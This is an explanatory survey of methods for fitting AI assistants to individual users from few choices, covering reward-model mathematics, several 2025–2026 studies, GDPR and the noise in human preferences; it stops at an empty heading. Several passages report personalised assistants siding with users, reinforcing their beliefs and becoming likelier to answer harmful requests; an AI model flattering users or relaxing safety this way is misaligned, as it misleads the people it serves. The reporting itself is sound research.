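# Aligning AI assistants to individual users from very little personal data: technical and legal limits

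## What it means to align an assistant to one person

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further until its responses match what people want. Researchers call this alignment. Developers usually pool judgements from many raters and tune one model for all users. Aligning an assistant to one person means fitting it to her preferences where they differ from the pooled judgements. She supplies very little data, perhaps a few dozen choices, a page of remembered facts or some weeks of chat.

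### How pooled training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. One such judgement is a comparison. From a large set of comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how much people are likely to like it. Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

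P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developer then tunes the assistant towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised case in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly the tuning favours high scores.

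If one user scores short responses at 2 and long ones at −2, and another does the reverse, each will pick her preferred length 98% of the time. When the developer pools equal numbers of their choices, short responses win exactly half the comparisons, so the reward model gives both lengths the same score and the assistant keeps its previous tendency towards short or long responses. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer with only one comparison per person cannot distinguish this population from one in which no one cares about length.

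If we add a medium-length response that both users score at 1, each user picks her favourite over it 73% of the time, but picks it over the response she dislikes 95% of the time. In the pooled data, it therefore beats each of the other two responses 61% of the time. The reward model ranks it first, by about 0.45, and an assistant tuned hard enough on that model will write almost nothing else, although neither user likes it best. In general, given unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the alternatives (the Borda count in voting theory), which tends to favour bland responses over ones that some people love and others hate.

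The voting rule is not to blame for this. If both users must have the same assistant, the medium response is the best choice on these numbers because it gives each of them 1, while a short or long response would give them an average of 0. Only separate assistants could give each user 2.

It is less clear how often real tastes clash like this. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded 1,500 short statements in which people from 75 countries described how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Some respondents wanted a human-like assistant and others rejected one. But the statements averaged 40 words, and someone who doesn't mention brevity in that space may still like it, so low counts are weak evidence of conflict. People agreed a good deal on a narrower task, rating summaries of Reddit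 posts. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the five most active raters each sided with the majority 81–87% of the time, which leaves little for personalization to improve.

### Facts, style and values

Products advertise several different things as personalisation. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes knowledge personalisation, where the model retains and uses information about its user, from preference personalisation, where it adjusts the length, formality and technical level of its answers, and value personalisation, where it adapts to the user's ideology or values.

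Here, only changes to an assistant's style or values count as aligning it to a person. If an assistant remembers that a user is vegetarian and leaves meat out of a dinner plan, it is applying the ordinary standard of a good answer to a better description of her situation. In the notation above, the fact is part of the prompt and r does not change. When the assistant writes shorter answers because she prefers them, or judges a moral question as she would, r itself becomes specific to her. The distinction is not sharp, since a remembered fact such as a religion invites guesses about values, but it is useful because a wrong guess about her taste can be checked only against her, while a factual error can be checked against the world.

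The running example is an invented user who lives in Lyon. She has compared ten pairs of responses, all to questions where she had already hinted at her own view, such as whether to leave a job before finding another or whether a rent cap would help her city. In every pair, one response was short and agreed with her, while the other was longer and raised objections. She picked the short, agreeing response eight times.

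Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% preference means that the preferred answer scores ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the other. That difference is the sum of the value she places on brevity and the value she places on agreement, and the ten choices don't determine how much comes from each. She may care only about length. She may want to hear that she is right, or she may have been right most of the time and picked the better answer.

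### Where a profile lives, and why it starts nearly empty

A profile is whatever a system holds about a user in order to adapt to her. It can live in three places.

The simplest is a set of memory notes, written statements that the assistant stores and later places in its prompt. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of people seeking relationship advice over five days, produced such notes in two ways. For one group of participants, a running summary of earlier conversations went into each new session. For another, a model turned a questionnaire into prose, so that a score of 4 out of 5 became "often stays on task". The user in Lyon might get the note "prefers brief answers". She could read it and notice that it leaves out agreement.

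A profile can also be a user vector. The developer first learns a small set of base reward functions r₁ … r_K from many users, then approximates one user's taste as a mixture:

r_user(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y),

where x is the prompt and y the response. The weights w₁ … w_K are the user vector, and they are all that the system has to find out about her. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used a relative of this scheme that mixes shared building blocks into ten artificial tokens (units of text, roughly word-sized) and puts them in front of the user's prompt. Their richest written profiles took 581 tokens on average. The price of compactness is that the numbers mean nothing to the user unless someone explains what they multiply.

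The last place to store a user's profile is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer trains for that user and loads on top of the shared model. A common type, LoRA, keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter needs about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. Storage and computing are probably no longer the main obstacle. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points to a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. An adapter is the hardest kind of profile to inspect, because the user's taste is stored as changes to the model's weights.

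Data is scarce because users rarely rate anything. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions of a large Chinese assistant and found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for programmers over nine weeks and found that about 200 of 36,000 turns received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, roughly one rating for every two users. At that rate, the average user would need almost ten years to give thirty ratings, and thirty is the smallest number of comparisons with which Dong and colleagues tested adaptation to a new user. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also carries less information than a comparison, because the user sees only one response.

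Behavioural signals are more plentiful. Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones in the same sessions. Behaviour is also harder to interpret, because someone who shares a response may be pleased with it or want to complain about it. So ten deliberate comparisons, as in the running example, are more than most users will ever give, and methods for fitting one person rely heavily on what other people chose.

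### Personal, pooled or bounded

Gârbacea makes the fullest recent case for fitting the individual, starting from the claim that every rule for pooling people's preferences favours someone. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not formally apply to reward models and draws only this lesson about favouritism from it.

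Suppose 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. Under the Bradley–Terry model, directness has a reward lead of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the original model was neutral and β is 10, the tuned assistant will favor directness by 58 to 1. A user who prefers caveats and is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets an assistant that goes against her preferences on all three. Personal models would help her without making the assistant worse for the majority, and she, rather than a few thousand raters, would choose the norms her assistant follows.

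The size of the gain is in dispute. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks. When people judge models fitted to themselves, the benefit looks much smaller. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people who had rated AI responses two years earlier and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants chose the individually fitted model's first response in 31.8% of trials, compared with 28.5% for a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings and 25% expected by chance. After full conversations, participants rated the individual model 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Most of the improvement over an off-the-shelf model came from a more diverse pool of ratings.

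That result favours the objection that pooled models are good enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never seen the alternative, and that averages hide the people whom pooling serves badly. *PRISM-X* refutes the first reply, because its participants saw the alternatives side by side. The second reply still holds, because a small average gain is compatible with a large one for users with unusual tastes. The experiment also used a small model (8 billion parameters) and two-year-old ratings of responses that the researchers had asked for in under 50 words. A stronger model with fresher data might do better.

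Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) had already argued for limits in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, published that May, three months after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory. They accepted most of the benefits that Gârbacea later claimed, but also listed the risks of dependence on the assistant, reinforcement of the user's existing beliefs, profiling and loss of privacy. They explicitly did not assume that a personalised assistant produces outcomes its user would endorse on reflection. They proposed three tiers of control. The law forbids some adaptations for everyone, such as adapting an assistant to incite genocide. Within the law, each provider decides what else to forbid, such as alignment with extreme political positions. The user sets whatever remains, and no lower tier can override a higher one.

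Later experiments gave some support to the worry about safety. Dong and colleagues found that fitting reward models to individuals could lower scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. This shows that personal fitting can weaken what a model learned in general training, but the experiments used a 2023 model and partly synthetic users, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current products.

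By 2026 the defenders of personal alignment had largely accepted limits on it. Gârbacea would let style, tone, length and level of expertise vary freely, would allow adaptation on value-laden topics only with transparency and user control, and would keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregated preferences as the main target and start instead from a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, they too would let language, register and legitimate trade-offs between values differ.

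The disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles suggest, but it includes the case of the user in Lyon. All of these proposals would allow her short answers. Neither Gârbacea nor Kazeev and Phan would let her assistant agree with her when she has the facts wrong. On a question of values, such as how much security to give up for a more interesting job, agreement might be legitimate adaptation or might just reinforce what she already thinks. A system that learns from her ten choices cannot distinguish a preference for brevity from a preference for agreement, so it may give her both.

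### The law that governs the profile

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It binds organisations established in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so it covers an American company whose assistant serves a user in Lyon. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how personal data are processed. For a consumer assistant, this is usually the company that offers it. When an employer provides the assistant to its staff, the employer may be the controller and the AI company a processor acting on its instructions. Independent national authorities enforce the law, such as the CNIL in France and the Data Protection Commission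 in Ireland, which takes the lead on many large American firms because their European headquarters are there. An authority can order a controller to stop processing or to erase data, and for the most serious breaches it can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Users can complain to an authority or go to court themselves, and the Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on how to interpret the regulation. Article 4(4) defines "profiling" separately, and an assistant's profile of a user may or may not meet that definition.

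## How a user's preferences are estimated from a few choices

Training a reward model normally takes thousands of comparisons, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, so the Lyon user's ten choices are too few to train one alone. Methods for very small datasets therefore learn common patterns of preference from other people, and use her choices only to estimate which of those patterns fit her.

### Mixing shared reward functions

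Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe a method called PReF that estimates a user vector from a few comparisons. They write the vector as λ and the base reward functions together as φ, so the weighted sum that gives user i's reward becomes

r_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y).

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between two responses matters:

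P(user i prefers A to B) = σ(λ_i · d), where d = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B).

Suppose there are two base functions, one for brevity and one for formality, and a user has λ = (2, −0.5), meaning she likes brevity and mildly dislikes formality. Response A scores 0.5 higher than B on brevity and 0.2 higher on formality, so d = (0.5, 0.2). Then λ · d = 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and σ(0.9) ≈ 0.71, so the predicted probability that she picks A is about 71%.

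To learn φ, PReF needs many users who have judged the same pairs of responses. Their choices form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair, and each cell records which response the user picked. If the formula is right, the log-odds behind this table are the product of two much smaller tables, one with a few weights per user and one with a few feature differences per pair. PReF first estimates both with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by a product of small ones. It then trains a neural network to produce the features from the text of a prompt and response, so that it can also score responses no one has rated.

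The base functions have no names. Stretching or rotating the features and adjusting the weights to compensate would leave every prediction unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest a label for each function after reading its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, with results such as "Informal vs. Formal".

When a new user arrives, φ stays fixed and only her weights are unknown. PReF finds them by regularised logistic regression, which means choosing the λ that minimises

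−Σ log σ(λ · d_s) + (β/2)‖λ‖²,

where d_s is the feature difference between the response she chose and the one she rejected in comparison s. The first term measures how badly the weights fit her choices. The second is a penalty on large weights, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, a user who picked the shorter response every time would get an infinite weight on brevity.

For the user in Lyon, suppose the base functions measure brevity and agreement, and the short, agreeing response was one unit higher on both in all ten pairs. She chose that response eight times, which fits any two weights that add up to about 1.39. With β = 1, the penalty shrinks the total to 1.08 and divides it evenly, so brevity and agreement each get a weight of 0.54. The even split comes entirely from the penalty, because two equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total.

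PReF can do better when it chooses its own questions. It keeps a matrix that adds up how much each past answer revealed about each combination of features,

H = Σ p_s(1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ + βI,

where p_s is the predicted probability for comparison s and I is the identity matrix. The next question is the pair whose difference d makes dᵀH⁻¹d largest, because that is where her weights leave the most room for error. For the user in Lyon, another pair of the old kind scores 0.42. A pair that sets a short response with objections against a long one that agrees with her scores 2. If she picks the short response with objections, her weights move to 0.88 for brevity and 0.20 for agreement, and if she picks the other they swap.

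In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. But the method can distinguish a preference for brevity from a preference for agreement only if some base function tracks agreement. If none does, the system attributes her choices to brevity and has no basis for choosing questions that would tell the two apart.

Once the system has estimated a user's weights, it can leave the language model unchanged and use the personal reward to pick the best of several drafts or to steer the wording as the model writes. With simulated users, the resulting responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. The simulated users were language models playing people with two fixed traits each, drawn from seven pairs of opposites. This setup suits PReF well because the method relies on the assumption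 that a short list of weights can describe a person's taste.

Shenfeld and colleagues say that ten answers are enough, though their one test with real people used 15. In that test, 28 volunteers each chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF used each volunteer's first 15 choices to fit that person's weights on base functions it had learned from simulated users. For the last 15 prompts, the volunteers chose between a default GPT-4o response and a version adapted to their fitted weights. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

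Real people preferred the adapted responses, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from personalization. If most of the volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, making the same adjustment for everyone could have been preferred about as often. The experiment did not include a comparison with responses fitted to the volunteers' pooled choices. *PRISM-X* did include such a control, and most of the gain there came from the pooled ratings.

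### A better starting point and a measure of doubt

PReF's penalty pulls every new user's weights towards zero, as if someone with no recorded choices had no preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the zero with a learned starting point. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt quickly to new tasks. Here each user is a task.

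In training, the system takes one user's comparisons, sets most of them aside, and moves the shared starting weights w₀ a small step towards fitting the rest:

w_user = w₀ − α∇L(w₀).

L measures how badly the weights fit, ∇L is the direction in which L grows fastest, and α is the size of the step. The system then tests the adapted weights on the comparisons that it set aside. It changes w₀ and the base reward functions so that the same step would have worked better, with more emphasis on users for whom the step worked badly. For a new user, the system takes the same single step from w₀ and stores only the two resulting weights. Cai and colleagues found that adding more base functions barely helped.

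The method was tested on PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 participants from many countries rated AI responses. For each new user, the system saw about three conversations and predicted the user's choices in about three others. It was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a shared reward model that ignores who is choosing. A version built on an older underlying model reached 64.9%, so part of the one-point gain probably comes from the newer model. None of the other personalization methods in the test beat the shared model by more than 0.3 points, and several did worse.

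For the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy, the method was right about 38% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With few test comparisons per person, chance alone could produce a score this low, so the result doesn't by itself show that the method misreads a group of people with unusual tastes. If every user had ten test comparisons and the model were right 65% of the time for each of them, the lowest-scoring tenth would still have an accuracy of about 37%.

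PReF uses its uncertainty about a user to choose questions, but predicts her preferences from its best estimate alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead stores a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the user's position in a learned space of tastes. Each comparison gives a separate estimate of that position, and the system averages the estimates, weighting each by its precision (one divided by the variance). If one answer puts her at 0.8 on one coordinate with variance 0.5, and another puts her at 0.2 with variance 1, the combined estimate is (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.6, with variance 1/3. The system then converts her distances from a set of reference tastes into weights on the base reward functions.

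Predictions become more cautious when the base functions that count for her disagree about a pair:

P = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)),

where m is the weighted average of the reward differences and v is their spread. In the earlier example m was 0.9, which gave 71%. With a spread of 2, the prediction drops to 66%.

On PRISM, this method predicted new users' choices 61.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for a shared model. Both figures are lower than Cai and colleagues' because the underlying model was much smaller. The method worked with as few as one comparison per user, without solving a new optimisation problem for each person. Calibration improved more clearly. Across all users, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. A system can use well-calibrated predictions to decide when to ask another question and when to act on the data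 it has.

The method would not necessarily detect the problem in Lyon, though, because it keeps a separate variance for each coordinate and doesn't record how errors in different coordinates are correlated. After her ten choices, the sum of her two weights is fairly certain, but the split between them is unknown. PReF's matrix H can represent that, whereas separate variances can do so only if one of the learned coordinates happens to line up with the contrast between brevity and agreement. Every further comparison also reduces all the variances, even if it repeats a question she has already answered.

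Lee and colleagues also ran PReF on simulated users with very different tastes. It scored 94.4% for users in the training data, against 90.3% for a shared model, but only 81.1% for new users, against 90.5%. Lee and colleagues were proposing a rival method and may not have got the best results from PReF, but this is the pattern one would expect if PReF fitted each new user too closely to a few answers. The result also conflicts with Shenfeld and colleagues' own simulations, where PReF beat a shared model after only five answers. So I think whether ten answers are enough depends heavily on how well the base functions suit the new user.

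### Putting the comparisons in the prompt

A language model can also read a user's choices directly. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) stores the user's comparisons as text rather than as weights, and places them in the prompt before each new question. In training, the model sees a few comparisons from one user and has to favour the response that the same user preferred on a different question. This is repeated for many users. In the film-review version of the task, the model used four or eight comparisons. It can also write a short description of the user before it answers, which the user could read and correct like any memory note.

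No large collection of real comparisons was suitable, so the team generated more than a million synthetic ones. They wrote 1,500 personas for general questions and had a language model choose responses for each persona. At first the choices were inconsistent. A persona with no stated diet might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The team had GPT-4o add details to each persona until the description determined the choice. This gave the model a consistent pattern to learn, but made the simulated users more consistent than people are likely to be.

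The skill carried over to real people. In a study with 50 participants and 11 questions, the personalised responses won 68% of the time against the original model and 72% against a model fine-tuned on varied responses without this method. As with PReF, some of the gain may not come from tailoring responses to the individual. Among simulated users, standard preference training won 72% against the original model, compared with 83% for FSPO, and the human study did not include that control. Singh and colleagues also kept to harmless topics such as travel recommendations and left out questions of value, so the result is weak evidence of how well FSPO would work for a user who asks whether a rent cap would help her city.

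### Choosing among finished responses

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a system that asks a user to compare possible responses to her question. Suppose she asks what to cook for dinner. The system writes 20 responses and converts each into 64 numbers that represent its content. It shows her the response it currently rates best next to a challenger, the response that could beat it by the most under some taste that still fits her earlier choices. Each choice rules out every taste that would have led to the opposite choice. The process stops when no challenger could beat the current best response by more than a set margin.

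UserAlign is fast because it assumes that people never make mistakes or contradict themselves. Pădurean and colleagues defend this assumption for short sessions on a single task, where preferences are usually clear. The user in Lyon fits it poorly, since she made the opposite choice in two of ten very similar comparisons. When no set of preferences fits all the answers, UserAlign uses its single best estimate. It carries nothing over to the next question, so there is no lasting profile, but she has to make another five or ten choices each time.

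The team recruited 960 people online and asked half to play a persona and half to follow their own tastes. Among those who followed their own tastes on food questions, UserAlign's selection beat the default response 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. A response picked at random from the same 20 candidates won only 44% of the time, so the comparisons clearly helped. It is less clear that UserAlign's method of choosing comparisons helped. Random comparisons led to win rates of 73% and 77%, and with 120 sessions per condition, gaps of six and nine points could be due to chance. Participants had also probably seen the winning response during the comparisons and picked it at least once, which may have made them more likely to pick it again.

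A system can also rank drafts without asking the user anything. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had a language model read part of a user's history and write 64 drafts. Some drafts were much closer than others to what the user had written, but general reward models were poor at finding them. Ma and colleagues trained a small network of 2.8 million parameters to do it. The network scores each draft using the language model's hidden states (the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text) for the question, the user's profile and the draft, so no second large model has to read the drafts.

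This method stores a user's past text and needs no comparisons from her. The typical user's history ranged from eight product reviews to 143 news headlines, depending on the dataset, and only a few items or a short summary went into the prompt. The method assumes that a good response resembles what she would have written herself, which is reasonable for a headline in her style but much less so for advice. Real people wrote the texts, but no one judged the results. The evaluation used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. By this measure, the small network beat four general reward models on all nine datasets, but a large reward model fine-tuned for each dataset did better still.

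In one test on explanations of product recommendations, they ranked each user's drafts with another user's fitted parameters or profile. This changed the average score by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, both for their own network and for the trained alternatives, including PReF, so the ranking was hardly personal. The language model had already adapted to the user when it wrote the drafts with her history in the prompt. The ranker added a general preference for drafts that looked most like human writing.

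### Adapters and memory notes

An adapter can represent much finer differences between users than a short vector can, but it needs far more data because it has tens of thousands of weights. Ten comparisons cannot determine that many, so training from scratch mostly fits the quirks of those ten. Cai and colleagues say they avoid separate parameters of this kind for this reason. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to do equally well. The ratio may differ for adapters, which are not whole reward models, but they have the same problem. An adapter suits users with a long record and fairly stable tastes.

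A single-sentence memory note, such as "prefers brief answers", can change the model's next response without further training, which helps explain why commercial assistants rely on stored text. Notes work well only if someone can put the preference into words and the model applies it only where it is relevant.

The first assumption often fails. PRISM's participants wrote their own instructions for an AI, and Shenfeld and colleagues compared these with PReF, with language models judging in the participants' place. Responses based on the written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, while PReF's did so 77% of the time after five answers. Notes that a system infers from comparisons have not done much better with real data. In Cai and colleagues' test, a method that writes a persona from a user's past choices predicted new PRISM users' choices 64.5% of the time, 0.3 percentage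 points above the shared model.

A complete description of the user can work very well. When Singh and colleagues gave a model the full persona of a simulated user, it won 91% of the time. The judge used the same persona, so this is close to a best case. Still, the result suggests that finding out what to put in the description is harder than using it.

### What fitting can cost

These experiments used different users, models and baselines, so their main results cannot be compared directly. Dong and colleagues tested eight methods under the same conditions on three datasets. Where users disagreed strongly, the gap between methods reached 36%. On the Reddit summaries, where the raters mostly agreed, all but one method performed about equally well.

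The best method trained one reward model on everyone's comparisons, together with a learned vector for each user. It beat a separate reward model per person by up to 6%. The worst method retrieved three of the user's past comparisons and put them in the prompt, and its accuracy was close to chance. It used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model that may have been too weak to learn from examples. FSPO's results suggest that training a model to learn from such examples makes a large difference.

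Sharing data across users helped least for people with unusual preferences, who most need a model fitted to them. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences, the pooled model did not, and the best method overall captured them only in part. Someone with unusual tastes and only ten comparisons has too little data for a separate model and too few similar users to borrow data from. Even for simulated new users, the reward model of the most similar known user was barely better than the pooled one. A meta-learning method came close to the accuracy of fully trained individual models, but it used between 30 and 300 comparisons.

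The losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning came from fine-tuning a separate reward model for each user. Dong and colleagues measured them with RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. An assistant tuned on such a reward model would probably get worse too, but they did not test one. The losses appeared on the two datasets with simulated users and were largely absent on the Reddit dataset, where there was little personal taste to learn. Each dataset had only five to eight users, and the simulated users' choices were perfectly consistent. Methods that leave the base functions fixed and fit only a few weights might reduce these losses.

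Two later experiments used newer models and looked at memory in the prompt, so they are related tests, not replications. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless memories made all five models tested more likely to answer harmful requests. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, retrieved memories or both. On average, scores worsened by 46% for including irrelevant personal facts, 42% for leaving out useful options and 62% for siding with the user. Accuracy on reasoning questions also fell. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose memories that were close to a question's topic but did not help answer it, so these percentages reflect unfavourable conditions, and everyday losses are probably smaller.

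## How much a few choices can reveal about a person

No method can learn more about a user than her choices reveal. Ten choices are a small sample, so part of any pattern in them is due to chance. People also sometimes change their answers when they see the same pair again. If the base reward functions leave out something a user cares about, more choices will not fill that gap.

### The error in a small sample

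PReF and its relatives describe a user by J weights, one for each base function. Suppose that the feature difference d in every comparison has length 1, that the questions cover all J directions evenly, and that the system starts with no expectations about the user. Each comparison then adds p(1 − p)ddᵀ to the information about her weights, as in PReF's matrix H. The factor p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, which it reaches when she is equally likely to pick either response. On average, ddᵀ gives each weight a share of 1/J. After n comparisons, the information about each weight is therefore at most n/(4J). The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is one over the square root of that, so it is at least about

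2√(J/n).

With five base functions and ten comparisons, the standard error of an estimated weight is about 1.4. If a user's true weight on brevity is 1, she will pick the response that is one unit briefer 73% of the time when two responses are otherwise the same. An estimate one standard error too low would predict 40%, and one standard error too high would predict 92%. Ten comparisons therefore can't reliably show whether she likes short responses. With 500 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.2 and the range narrows to 69–77%, but hardly anyone will make that many. The formula for the standard error is a large-sample approximation, so it is only a rough guide for ten comparisons.

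A system can estimate one weight more accurately by ignoring the others. If it asks all ten questions about brevity, the error on that weight drops to 2/√10, or about 0.6, but it learns nothing about the other four.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which lowers the error by pulling the user's weights towards the population's average. With a penalty of strength β, the estimate is roughly

(I × her own estimate + β × the average) / (I + β), with I = n/(4J).

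With ten comparisons, five base functions and β = 1, I is 0.5, so her own choices count for one third of the estimate and everyone else's for two thirds. The random error shrinks from 1.4 to about 0.5. But if her true weight is 1.5 above the average, the estimate will typically be only 0.5 above it. After 500 comparisons, her own choices would count for 96% of the estimate. Regularisation will probably help most users, because most people are fairly close to the average, but for someone with unusual tastes it removes much of the difference the system was supposed to detect.

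### Answers that change after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like responses that draw on their stored memories. Ten participants judged some pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases. This 68% agreement is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

Suppose each answer matches the person's lasting preference with probability q, independently of her other answers. Two answers to the same question agree if both match or both fail to match, so

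q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68,

which gives q = 0.8. On this estimate, a user with a completely fixed taste for short, agreeing responses would pick them about eight times out of ten. That is what the user in Lyon did, so her two exceptions may have been slips.

The same figure limits how many kinds of user ten answers can tell apart. A yes-or-no answer that is always right carries at most one bit of information. An answer that is right 80% of the time carries at most

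1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits.

Ten such answers carry at most 2.8 bits, enough to separate about seven equally likely types of user (2^2.8 ≈ 7), whereas ten perfectly reliable answers could separate 1,024. Even seven is optimistic, because every question would have to divide the remaining types as evenly as possible.

The estimate rests on only 75 repeats from ten people. If the repeats were independent, the 95% confidence interval for agreement would run from about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to anywhere from two to about 25 types. The real uncertainty is larger because many repeats came from the same person. The study also used only pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, and people may be less consistent about responses that are more alike. But participants could answer "about the same", and a repeat with that answer seems to count as a disagreement, so fewer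 than 32% of repeats may have been outright reversals.

The calculation also assumes that every question is equally error-prone, which is not quite true. Participants who had called a response much better chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for those who had called it slightly better. Treating the two groups separately still gives about 0.28 bits per answer, but larger differences would matter more. In the extreme case, people would answer 36% of questions with perfect consistency and the rest at random. Agreement would still be 68%, but a system that could identify the consistent answers would get 3.6 bits from ten answers, enough to distinguish about twelve types.

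Errors may not be independent either. Someone who always picks the first response she reads will agree with herself every time she repeats a comparison with the responses in the same order, but her answers will reveal nothing about her taste. Agreement can therefore overstate how informative the answers are.

Inconsistency also limits how well any personal model can score in a test, because the test choices are noisy too. Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalization as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the user's own consistency, which they think is probably no higher than 0.9. If a user's choices match their lasting tastes 80% of the time, a system that knew those tastes perfectly would still mispredict one choice in five, so an accuracy of 65% should be judged against a maximum of about 80%.

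### Preferences that people make up on the spot

The calculation so far assumes that a lasting preference lies behind every answer, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue is often false. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and when the question is reworded. A constructed preference is put together when a person is asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may differ next time. Sometimes people have no preference and answer only because someone has asked. The political scientist Philip Converse described such "non-attitudes" in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly correlated over time.

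Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the text was exactly the same. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

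The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as no preference, 14 as constructed, four as measurement errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They had picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not apply to answers in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' own reading of the exchanges. The person who scored a greeting at 10 may have had a reason, such as having just seen a better greeting from another model. Comparisons avoid some of this problem because the person always sees the alternative.

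Defenders of the standard approach can reply that this needs no new theory, because someone who picks A over B in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula can already represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object that the formula cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from an answer that depends on wording. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, 17% of the ratings for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

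Wording matters for the user in Lyon because she hinted at her own view in all ten questions. She may have wanted agreement only because she had just taken a position. If so, the preference is real in that setting but may disappear when she asks a neutral question. A system could check by repeating or rewording two or three questions, but with only ten questions, each check leaves one fewer for learning something new.

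### Tastes that no training user revealed

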